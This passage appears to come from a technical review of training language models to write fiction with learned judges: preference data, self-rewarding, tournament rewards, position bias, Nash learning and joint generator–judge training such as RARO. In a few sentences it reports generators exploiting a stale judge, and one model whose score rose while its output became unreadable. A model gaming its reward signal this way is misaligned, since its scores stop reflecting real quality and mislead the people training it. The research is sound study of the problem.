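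Liao and colleagues tested DRIFT on summarization and measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap between a summary and its reference. A 3-billion-parameter model started at 44.0 and reached 47.3 after one round and 48.7 after four. SPIN reached 46.1 in the second round but fell to 44.9 by the fourth. New output from the generator was important for DRIFT's gains. When the researchers reused the first round's summaries for three more passes, the score stayed between 47.3 and 47.5.

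Word overlap is a suitable measure when the goal is imitation, but it can't show that a summary is better than its reference. DRIFT also depends on the texts sharing long passages. Two stories for the same prompt may share little beyond common words, so deleting the overlap would probably help less with fiction.

In preliminary experiments, Xia and colleagues used origin labels to train a judge directly on human stories against stories by language models. Training converged quickly, but the judge performed poorly, which they attributed to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of story. They then had two language models continue the same human story, showed only one of them the author's continuation, and labelled that model's version the winner. Both texts were now machine-written, so the judge could no longer rely on the difference between human and machine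 prose.

### Readers' preferences

Readers can choose between two drafts by the same generator, and they can prefer a generated story to a human one. Their verdicts come closest to what the judge should measure, but collecting them for all new output is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore usually train the judge on existing verdicts and rely on it to generalize.

Fein and colleagues took 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they paired two stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until this was true of only half.

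This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on much larger sets reached only about 65% agreement without the rule on posting times. Without length balancing, it reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

After the filtering, the votes measure which of two short stories, averaging 550 words, was more popular with one forum's readers. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation also affect votes. To find patterns in the winners, they trained a simple model on 32 features of the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of the verdicts. Winning stories had more of the protagonist's inner thoughts, more self-referential storytelling and more witty dialogue. The strongest sign of a losing story was a sustained focus on a first-person narrator's perspective. A generator trained on these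 preferences might learn to avoid that kind of narration, although many good novels use it.

Votes also don't show how well a judge will rate generated stories, because people wrote both stories in every pair. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked 46 crowd-workers to compare the stories the judge scored highest and lowest. The workers preferred the judge's favourite only 56.4% of the time. The stories may have been too similar in quality for readers to have a clear preference, but a generator in training also produces drafts of similar quality. On five other tests, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text and where guessing would score 50%, the judge scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

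In more than half of Xia and colleagues' training pairs, a language model picked the better of two machine-written stories. Another 30,000 pairs match a human story with a deliberately weakened rewrite, and 10,000 match the output of a model that saw the author's continuation with the output of one that did not. Only about 6,000 use the popularity of human stories on the Chinese site Douban. The test set has a similar mixture of labels. Four language models rated the candidate stories, and people checked the result or ranked the stories themselves when the models disagreed strongly. A judge's high score on this test therefore partly reflects agreement with other language models.

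*EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of stories, on a scale of 1 to 5, from two existing collections, StoryER and HANNA. A language model received two stories with their ratings and wrote explanations for the ratings in the voices of different critics, such as an academic or a sharp-tongued reviewer. The model then filtered its own explanations. One check replaced the ratings with ones that contradicted the explanation, and kept the explanation only if the model noticed the contradiction. The judge learned to produce both the model's explanations and the human ratings.

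For *Rewarding Creativity*, professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs without giving reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. The first stage of training used an explanation only if Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first, and about 1,400 pairs passed. The second stage used the remaining human labels and new pairs on which several strong language models agreed. Requiring agreement removes some of the models' errors but not the ones they share. In this stage, the judge received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

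The table compares the best general-purpose model in each test with a judge trained to evaluate stories. Percentages show how often the judge was right. The last two rows show correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect. The tests differ too much to compare one row with another.

| Test | Source of the correct answer | General-purpose model | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two Reddit stories | Upvotes | 73% | 78% |
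| Best of four stories | Language models' ratings, checked by people | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Better of two story continuations | Professional screenwriters | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| Ratings in StoryER | Human raters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Ratings in HANNA | Human raters | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Training helped in every test, raising accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points in the tests that measured it. The gain is larger for small models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters agreed with Reddit's voters on 58% of pairs without this training, and a judge built on a model of that size reached 78%. Small trained judges can therefore outperform much larger general-purpose models, which matters because the judge must score every draft.

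The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should explain its verdict. Explanations made Fein and colleagues' judge less accurate. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the judge that explained itself reached 68.3% accuracy, while a judge that only gave scores reached 54.1%, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also got their best results with explanations. One possible reason for the difference is that Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs as the screenwriters provided. Another is that *Rewarding Creativity* went on to reward its judge for correct verdicts, whereas Fein and colleagues only trained theirs to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1.

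A more accurate judge seems to produce a better generator. *Rewarding Creativity* trained a story generator with each of its two judges, and human evaluators preferred the stories from the generator trained with the more accurate judge in 62.7% of comparisons. That generator's stories also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and lost in 25.4%. The target stories in the training data were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, so the result does not extend to whole novels.

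With a frozen judge of preferences, the generator can surpass the reference texts and still increase its reward, whereas a judge of origin gives training a natural stopping point once the output matches those texts. Training settles where the KL penalty outweighs the next gain in score, or continues until the researchers stop it. Being able to improve past the reference texts is an advantage as long as higher scores mean better stories, but the judge learned from a fixed set of texts, and its scores become less reliable as the generator's output moves away from them.

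### Deliberately flawed texts

Another way to obtain a label is to make one text worse on purpose. Xia and colleagues produced their 30,000 rewrites this way. A language model rewrote human stories under instructions that limited the damage, for example to the ending, and the original counted as the winner. The two versions share most of their wording, so the judge has to find the flaw and can't rely on differences in topic or length. But a new ending isn't always worse, and they used only 20 samples to check the assumption that the human version is better.

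*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a contest between language models to search for flaws in Chinese greetings, such as wishes for the Spring Festival or a new car. One model writes bad greetings meant to pass as good ones, and a second, the detector, labels greetings good or bad. When the detector makes a mistake, a third model, the reflector, compares its label with a reference label, identifies the cause and suggests a correction, such as paying more attention to emotional flatness. The contest improves the detector's instructions rather than its weights. A judge then uses the finished instructions to reward a separate generator, which never has to write bad greetings.

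Wei and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 greetings that internet users often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 that they mostly ignored. It classified 85.5% correctly. It accepted 97.7% of the popular greetings, but its precision of 78.5% implies that it also accepted about 27% of the unpopular ones. Without the reflector, it accepted about 46% of the unpopular greetings. (Wei and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.0% for this version, but their precision and recall figures imply about 77%.) Flawed texts alone were therefore not enough, and much of the method's success came from the reflector's reference labels, which were taken from preference data or human annotators.

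Training against the lenient judge still produced a good greeting writer. Human experts approved 95.0% of its greetings for common occasions, compared with 90.0% for a model that had only imitated good examples and 57.6% for the original model. For less common occasions, the figures were 92.4%, 86.2% and 53.8%. Greetings are short and conventional, so avoiding mistakes may be most of what makes one acceptable. Wei and colleagues say that longer stories and poetry remain untested.

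A judge trained on flawed texts learns to recognize the flaws that someone thought to include. A generator that avoids them all receives full marks, even if its stories are dull in other ways. The labels also become less reliable as the first model improves. If it writes a "bad" greeting that nobody can distinguish from a good one, the greeting may be good and the label wrong. Such a case can be settled only by a check from outside the contest, either by readers or by a validator that tests the judge's objections.

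### The model's own verdicts

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the outside source of labels. They argued that human preferences may limit a judge to human ability and that a frozen judge can't improve while the generator trains. Their method uses one model as both generator and judge. The model writes several replies to a prompt, scores them by following written instructions, and trains with DPO to prefer the replies it scored higher. The improved model then writes and scores the next round of replies.

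Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama 2 70B, and the resulting model beat several well-known systems of the time, including Claude 2 and an early GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of replies to instructions. They also reported that the model became better at judging. Those results are for chat replies, which assistant models have already been trained heavily to write. Stories are harder, because Fein and colleagues found that small untrained models agreed with readers on only 56 to 60% of pairs. A small generator that labelled its own stories would therefore disagree with readers on roughly two pairs in five. If those errors were random, training on many pairs would partly average them out, but a consistent preference for a certain style would grow stronger each round.

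*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version that makes this drift easy to calculate. There, a reply's reward is its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$, so the model favours whatever it already finds likely. Using this reward in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current model as the starting point, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

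When $\beta$ is 1, one round has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, and each further round halves the temperature again. A reply that starts with probability 0.6, with two rivals at 0.3 and 0.1, reaches 0.78 after one round, 0.94 after two and above 0.99 after three. This improves the model if the reply was also the best one, but if it was a cliché, the model now writes the cliché almost every time. No round adds new information about quality. In the full method, the model gives a considered score, which can differ from the reply's probability, so the drift need not be this fast or in this direction.

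According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the original method also neglects the model's judging while training it to write. Once the judging stops improving, the feedback becomes less useful and the generator starts to exploit it. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, has the same model also evaluate its own verdicts and train on the better ones. It also counteracts judges' tendency to prefer long replies. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to mathematics, where the model judges individual steps of a solution.

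Meta-Rewarding can make a model's verdicts more careful, but all three jobs still use the same weights. A model biased toward tidy endings may also give high ratings to verdicts that reward them. The risk is greater for fiction because, as Xia and colleagues found, existing judges tend to favor machine-written stories over human ones. Training a model only on its own verdicts provides no signal that readers disagree.

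| Label source | Where training comes to rest | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | The generator's output has the same distribution as the reference texts | Low per label, but requires a supply of good reference texts | The judge relies on surface differences, and the generator gains nothing by surpassing the references |
| Readers' preferences | Where the KL penalty outweighs further gains in score | Low for existing votes, high for experts or new output | The judge learns one group's taste and becomes less reliable on new kinds of text |
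| Deliberately flawed texts | The judge no longer finds any of the planted flaws | Low, plus some trusted labels to correct mistakes | The judge misses flaws that nobody planted and accepts weak texts |
| The model's own verdicts | The texts the model already prefers; in the simplified version, the single likeliest text | Computing time only | Each round reinforces the model's biases without outside correction |

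## Turning comparisons between texts into a reward

A judge that compares two stories produces a result for that pair, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for each story in the group. The most thorough way to get one is a round robin, in which the judge compares every story with every other and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

### A round robin of four stories

Suppose the generator writes stories A, B, C and D for the prompt about the library book, and the judge consistently ranks them in that order. Four stories form six pairs, with these results:

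| Story | Beats | Win rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | −1.34 |

The win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so A's advantage is 0.5/0.373, or 1.34.

The rewards depend only on how the four stories compare with each other. Training therefore makes D less likely even if all four are fit to publish, and A more likely even if all four are barely readable. The average reward stays at one half, as in any contest between the generator's own samples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used relative rewards like these to train a model to write research reports. They used the reward curve only to check that the calculation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

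A real judge also ranks some stories in the wrong order. Even the best judge Xia and colleagues trained would give the largest advantage to the wrong story in one group out of four.

Scoring each story separately would take less computation, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that separate scores become less useful as the generator improves. The scores of its drafts fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the gaps between drafts become about as small as the variation when the judge scores one draft repeatedly. GRPO's scaling then magnifies the noise. Comparisons make small differences easier to see, but their results are noisy too. If four drafts are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, some drafts still win more often than others, and GRPO scales up those chance differences.

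### Position bias

Language models that compare texts often favour one because of its position in the prompt. For *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. After a first round of training on Claude's evaluations, their own judge tended to favour the second text.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. If $P(A, B)$ is the judge's probability that A wins when A comes first, the corrected probability is

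$$\bar P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(A,B) + 1 - P(B,A)\big]$$

Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 when A comes first, and B wins with probability 0.4 when B comes first. A's corrected probability is then (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, and B's is 0.3. These add up to 1, unlike the raw figures of 0.8 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' judge gives each text a score, so they add each text's scores from the two orders and compare the totals.

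Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. A group of $N$ stories has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and so needs $N(N-1)$ calls, which is 12 for four stories, 56 for eight and 240 for sixteen.

Researchers can also reduce position bias while training the judge. Jia and colleagues gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the judge was choosing more often at the time. If it chose the first text in 60 cases out of 100, a correct choice of the first text counted 0.8 and a correct choice of the second counted 1.2. Reinforcement learning alone had already brought the average share of first-text choices close to 50%, and the weights reduced the swings from batch to batch. Order can still affect individual pairs when the average is 50%, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

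### Fewer comparisons

The design that takes the least compute compares each story with a single opponent, but its reward is coarse. A story that would win two thirds of its comparisons receives a reward of 1 with probability two thirds and 0 otherwise.

Another option is to compare every story for a prompt with the same reference. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) rewarded short stories only if a judge preferred them to a human story for the same Reddit prompt. The win rate, as measured by a second, stronger judge, rose from 2% before training to 22% after. If each story has a 2% chance of winning, all eight stories in a group lose about 85% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. A reference that the generator almost always beats causes the same problem.

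Zhang and colleagues avoid a growing gap by using an anchor that the current generator writes itself, always taking the likeliest next token. Comparing the other texts with this anchor is cheap but doesn't rank them precisely, because two texts that both beat it easily may get similar scores. They therefore use the anchor only to seed a knockout tournament, in which the strongest text first meets the weakest. The final rank, counted from 0 for the best text, sets the reward:

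$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

For four texts this again gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Zhang and colleagues compared five formats on travel planning, with groups of eight texts. In a Swiss system, the judge compares texts with equal win-loss records, and in double elimination a text drops out after two losses. The table shows how often the trained model's plans beat a reference plan. Before reinforcement learning, the rate was 16.4%.

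| Format | Comparisons for 8 texts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as the round robin while using half as many comparisons. On three writing benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the knockout averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for the same model trained on separate scores and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. The benchmarks include summaries and answers to questions, and language models graded all of the texts.

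Yang and colleagues run repeated knockout tournaments with random pairings, and each win earns a point. Suppose a judge consistently ranks four stories A, B, C and D, from best to worst. A earns two points in every tournament. B earns one unless it meets A in the first round, which happens a third of the time. In that case C beats D and earns the point. The average scores are 2, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so repeated knockouts put the stories in the right order but favour the winner more strongly than a round robin does.

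With eight research reports per prompt, three knockout tournaments took 21 judge calls and led to a benchmark score of 52.3 after one pass through the training data. Comparing all 28 pairs, each in one order, led to 46.3, as did four tournaments, while methods that scored each report separately averaged 39.0. After the second pass, the score for three tournaments had fallen to 47.8 and the score for four had risen to 55.0. Comparing all pairs reached 50.6, and the best method with separate scores reached 50.7. These results are too erratic to show which format is best. Each figure comes from a single run, and the same language model judged both training and evaluation.

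### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues draw the opponent from the current group. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), works as follows:

1. The generator writes a group of texts for one prompt, for example 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the temporary reference.
3. The judge compares the texts in the group with the reference and gives both texts in each comparison a score.
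4. A text receives +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. This number is the advantage, without further scaling.
5. The program discards the prompt if the rewards are too one-sided, with an average above 0.6 or below −0.6. In a group of 16, between 4 and 12 texts must win.

The last step removes groups whose reference happens to be unusually good or bad. In the four-story example, averaging over the possible opponents gives rewards of +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1. BRPO therefore ranks stories as a round robin does, but it needs only $N-1$ comparisons and is noisier in each group. Jia and colleagues considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected the idea because the generator would soon produce better texts.

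Jia and colleagues' judge is a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes criteria for the task, then a critique, then two scores from 0 to 10. They selected about 10,000 pairs of texts from a company collection of human preferences. Claude evaluated 1,000 of these pairs in both orders, and the judge first learned from the 500 pairs on which Claude was right both times. During reinforcement learning, the judge received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with a smaller reward if it separated the texts by less than two points. The training program skipped pairs on which the judge's repeated attempts were all right or all wrong. Eventually it was skipping more than 95% of pairs, and they stopped early because training had become too slow.

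The finished judge was weak, agreeing with the preferred choice on only 57.5% of cultural and creative texts and 54.8% of everyday ones, such as messages to friends. Taking the majority of eight votes raised these figures to 59.2% and 57.6%. A conventional judge, which gives each text one score, reached 64.7% and 62.8% when trained on all 200,000 pairs in the collection.

Each judge was then used to train generators from the same starting models, the conventional judge with GRPO and the comparing judge with BRPO. Writing-Zero started from a base model without fine-tuning on examples, and Writing-R1 from a model already tuned to follow instructions. The table gives scores on the public WritingBench and on 211 mostly Chinese requests, scored by a separate judge trained on human ratings.

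| Model | WritingBench | 211 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, separate scores and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-Zero, two votes per comparison | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Tuned model, separate scores and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 3.20 |

The score of 8.87 is misleading. Jia and colleagues found that much of this model's output had become unreadable. On 166 requests, human evaluators preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model in 47 cases and the starting model in 13, with 106 ties. Against the model trained on separate scores, Writing-R1 won 28 and lost 18, with 120 ties. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance, so the human evaluations support the training as a whole more strongly than they support using comparisons instead of separate scores.

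Training with the less accurate judge nevertheless led to higher scores on the 211 requests, whereas in *Rewarding Creativity* training with the more accurate judge produced the better story generator. Writing-Zero differs from its baseline in the type of judge, the form of the verdict and the training algorithm, so it's unclear from the results which of these helped. The sample requests are for short pieces, such as a farewell card for a cat after 15 years together.

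### Rewards for ties

A judge may give two texts equal scores, or pick a different winner when their order is swapped. If each text receives half a win in these cases, the group's average win rate stays at one half. In Zhang and colleagues' round robin, only a strictly higher score counts as a win, so neither text gains from a tie.

BRPO scores a tie as −1, the same as a loss. When the judge votes more than once, a text must win every vote to receive +1. If two texts are equally good and each vote is a coin flip, a text wins both of two votes a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.5. This penalty falls mainly on close comparisons and so favours texts that win clearly, whereas a penalty that affected all texts equally would not change the average direction of training. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent votes should count as 0 instead.

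When all texts in a group tie, counting each tie as half a win gives them identical rewards, so the generator learns nothing from the group under GRPO. BRPO gives them all −1 and discards the group. A method that forces the texts into a ranking would still produce advantages of up to ±1.34 for four stories the judge could not tell apart.

### Probability, logarithm or logit

Some judges give a probability $p$ that a text wins, or that it is a reference text. The reward can be $p$ itself, its logarithm or its logit, which is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Two other functions, $-\log(1-p)$ and the square root of the odds, are also possible:

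| $p$ | $\log p$ | Logit | $-\log(1-p)$ | Square root of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 3 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 31.6 |

Damani and colleagues argue for using $p$ as the reward. Their judge estimates the probability $p$ that a human wrote a text, and the generator receives $p$ only if the text also passes a separate test, which for stories is to beat the human story. A text that fails gets 0. The logit is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so if it were the reward, a story that passed the test but looked machine-written would earn less than one that failed. The logarithm of $p$ has the same defect.

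Their other argument is about variance. The last three functions in the table have no upper limit, so one text that the judge is very confident about can dominate an update, whereas the probability $p$ always lies between 0 and 1. With an ideal discriminator, all four functions that Damani and colleagues analyse (the table's last three and $p$ itself) are highest when the generator's distribution matches the human one, but they measure the distance between the two distributions differently. The logit gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $p$ gives the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is bounded.

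This argument is mathematical, and Damani and colleagues used $p$ in all their experiments. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so large rewards led to large updates. With the division, the scale of the rewards cancels and only their relative spacing matters. For four stories with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, rewarding $p$ gives advantages of −1.70, 0.26, 0.70 and 0.74, while rewarding the logit gives −1.32, −0.47, 0.45 and 1.35. Rewarding $p$ therefore barely separates the two highest-rated stories, which is a drawback only if the judge can reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

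The choice also affects how much a generator gains from taking risks. For a Bradley-Terry judge, the logit of the win probability is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the opponent's stories all score 0. A generator whose stories all score 1 wins 73% of the time. A generator whose stories score 10 half the time and −5 the other half has a higher average score, 2.5, but wins only about 50% of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the generator with the highest average score can differ from the one most likely to win, even when the Bradley-Terry formula describes preferences perfectly.

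### Preference cycles

The formula fails altogether when preferences form a circle. Suppose readers prefer tense stories to comic ones 70% of the time, comic to lyrical ones 70% of the time, and lyrical to tense ones 70% of the time. If the training data contains equal numbers of each pair, every style wins half its comparisons overall, so a Bradley-Terry judge gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

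A judge that compares the texts directly can represent the circle, but the generator may then keep going around it forever. If the generator writes only tense stories, a new version can beat it 70% of the time with lyrical ones. The next version wins with comic stories, and the one after that wins by returning to tense ones, so the generator ends up where it started even though each version beat the last.

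Mixing the styles solves the problem. If the generator writes each style a third of the time, a tense story beats its output with probability (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3, or 50%. The same is true of the other styles, so no opponent can win more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Majority preferences can form a circle even if every reader is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks the styles tense, comic, lyrical, a second ranks them comic, lyrical, tense, and a third ranks them lyrical, tense, comic. Two of the three prefer tense to comic, two prefer comic to lyrical, and two prefer lyrical to tense. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups, making up 34.5%, 34.5% and 31% of readers, disagree about three texts. One text has a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than the others, so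 a generator that maximises the score writes only that text. At the Nash equilibrium, a generator writes the three texts 34.5%, 34.5% and 31% of the time. A small change in the sizes of the groups can make the score-maximising generator switch entirely to another text, but it barely changes the equilibrium mixture.

### Nash learning and self-play

Munos and colleagues make this equilibrium the goal of training. If $\mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a text from generator $\pi$ to one from generator $\pi'$, they seek

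$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the generator whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. The judge must satisfy $\mathcal P(y \succ y') = 1 - \mathcal P(y' \succ y)$, which a judge with position bias violates unless researchers correct for the order. The two players' win rates then add up to 1, and $\pi^*$ wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls this solution the von Neumann winner.

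A KL penalty on both players keeps them close to the starting model:

$$\mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Without it there may be several.

Two later methods share the name Self-Play Preference Optimization and seek the same kind of equilibrium. In SPO, which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, the reward is a text's win rate against other samples from the current generator, as in the round robin. Wu, Sun and colleagues introduced SPPO in the same year. SPPO adjusts the new generator's probabilities to fit the win rates, by minimising

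$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big[\hat{\mathcal P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\hat{\mathcal P}(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the estimated win rate of text $y$ against the current generator $\pi_t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, a text that wins 80% of its comparisons should become $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely.

The proofs for SPO and SPPO concern the average of all versions of the generator, and the latest version may keep moving. In the three-style example, let $p_i$ be the current share of style $i$ and $a_i$ its win rate against the current mixture. SPPO's ideal update multiplies each share by $e^{\eta a_i}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The distance from the equilibrium $p^*$, where each share is a third, then changes by

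$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \| p_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \| p) = \log \sum_i p_i e^{\eta a_i} - \eta \sum_i p^*_i a_i \;\ge\; \eta\Big(\sum_i p_i a_i - \sum_i p^*_i a_i\Big) = 0$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Both sums in the last bracket equal one half, since the current mixture and the equal mixture each win half their comparisons with the current mixture. The update therefore never brings the generator closer to the equilibrium. With $\eta = 1$, shares of 50% tense, 30% comic and 20% lyrical become 51%, 28% and 21%. To use the average, researchers would have to keep every version of the generator and pick one at random for each story, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models.

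Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, whose latest version converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Each new text faces one opponent, which comes from a blend of the current generator and the starting model:

$$\pi_{\text{opponent}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the current generator writes tense stories 80% of the time and each of the other two styles 10% of the time, while the starting model writes all three equally often. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the opponent writes tense stories about 59% of the time. This pull towards the starting model counteracts the circling. The proof covers generators that store a separate probability for every possible text, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version updates a neural network with policy gradients. A variant called Nash-EMA uses a running average of earlier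 weights as the opponent.

None of the three methods was designed specifically for fiction. Munos and colleagues tested theirs on summaries, Swamy and colleagues on simulated robots, and Wu, Sun and colleagues on chat replies. In their basic form, all three assume that the judge's preferences stay fixed. According to the survey, the analysis by Munos and colleagues treats those preferences as known, so the equilibrium reflects the judge's errors as well as readers' tastes. Munos and colleagues argue that a judge of pairs depends less on its training texts than a judge that scores single texts, because it compares two texts directly instead of scoring one against an implicit average. Their derivation assumes unlimited training data, and a judge trained on a finite set can still misjudge a style missing from that set. Retraining the judge on the generator's new stories could correct such errors,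 but every update would change the game, and the convergence proofs would no longer apply.

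## Training the generator and the judge together

Without convergence proofs, the case for training the generator and the judge together rests on experiments. One alternative is to use no trained judge. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, scores the stories with a general-purpose language model and a detailed rubric, partly to avoid the risk that a trained judge becomes outdated.

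Three recent systems train the generator and the judge together, using large language models: RARO (Cai and colleagues), VARL (Damani and colleagues) and RAL (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*). All three use origin labels, so the judge learns to tell reference texts from generated ones.

### The loop step by step

1. Choose the starting models. RARO uses one set of weights for both jobs, and the prompt tells the model whether to write or to judge. VARL starts with two copies of the same model. RAL uses two separate models, so the judge can be much larger than the generator.
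2. Warm up the judge, if it needs it. VARL adds an untrained output layer to its judge, whose first scores are therefore meaningless, and trains only the judge for the first 20 steps. RARO has no such phase, although Cai and colleagues suggest that pretraining the judge might speed up learning.
3. Sample new texts. For each prompt the generator writes a group, with 8 texts in VARL and 16 in RARO. If the generator reasons before it writes, the program removes the reasoning, so that the judge sees only the finished text.
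4. Collect verdicts. The judge sees each text either alone or next to the reference text for the same prompt. It can write out its reasons first or answer at once.
5. Update the generator. All three systems turn the verdicts into rewards and apply GRPO, usually with a small KL penalty.
6. Update the judge on the new texts and the reference texts, often with some of the generator's older texts mixed in. The balance between the two models matters here, as it did for SeqGAN. RARO sets the balance by weighting the two losses in a shared update. RAL and VARL plan one judge update per generator update, but skip it when the judge is already too accurate.
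7. Repeat from step 3, and stop after a fixed number of steps or passes through the data. The judge's score can't serve as a stopping rule, because a rising score may mean that the texts have improved or that the judge has got worse. Cai and colleagues save versions of the model along the way and keep the one that does best on separate validation prompts.

### RARO's rewards

The theory behind RARO starts from ordinary imitation, which makes the expert's texts as probable as possible. For a generator that reasons before it answers, this probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the expert's text, and nobody can compute that sum. Cai and colleagues therefore train a judge with weights $\phi$ and let the generator follow its score $r_\phi$. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, written in logarithms, is

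$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x)$$

where $Z_\phi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The judge's weights should make this quantity as large as possible, on average, for the expert's texts. The derivative of $\log Z_\phi$ is an average over the generator's own texts, so the direction of improvement is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

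The first term raises the scores of expert texts and the second lowers the scores of generated ones. If the score is the judge's probability of answering "expert", updating the judge in this direction amounts to rewarding it for each correct verdict. Training the generator against the judge therefore has the same goal as imitation, but the generator learns from its own output.

This derivation applies to a judge that sees one text at a time. In practice RARO's judge compares an expert text with a generated one, and reasons before it names a winner or a tie. The rewards are

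$$R_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{names the expert text}] + \tau_{J}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{names the generated text}] + \tau_{G}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues set $\tau_G$ to 0.6. Suppose the generator writes 16 poems for one prompt, and the judge prefers 2 of them to the human poem, calls 8 ties and rejects 6. The average reward is 0.425. RARO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.575 for a win, +0.175 for a tie and −0.425 for a loss.

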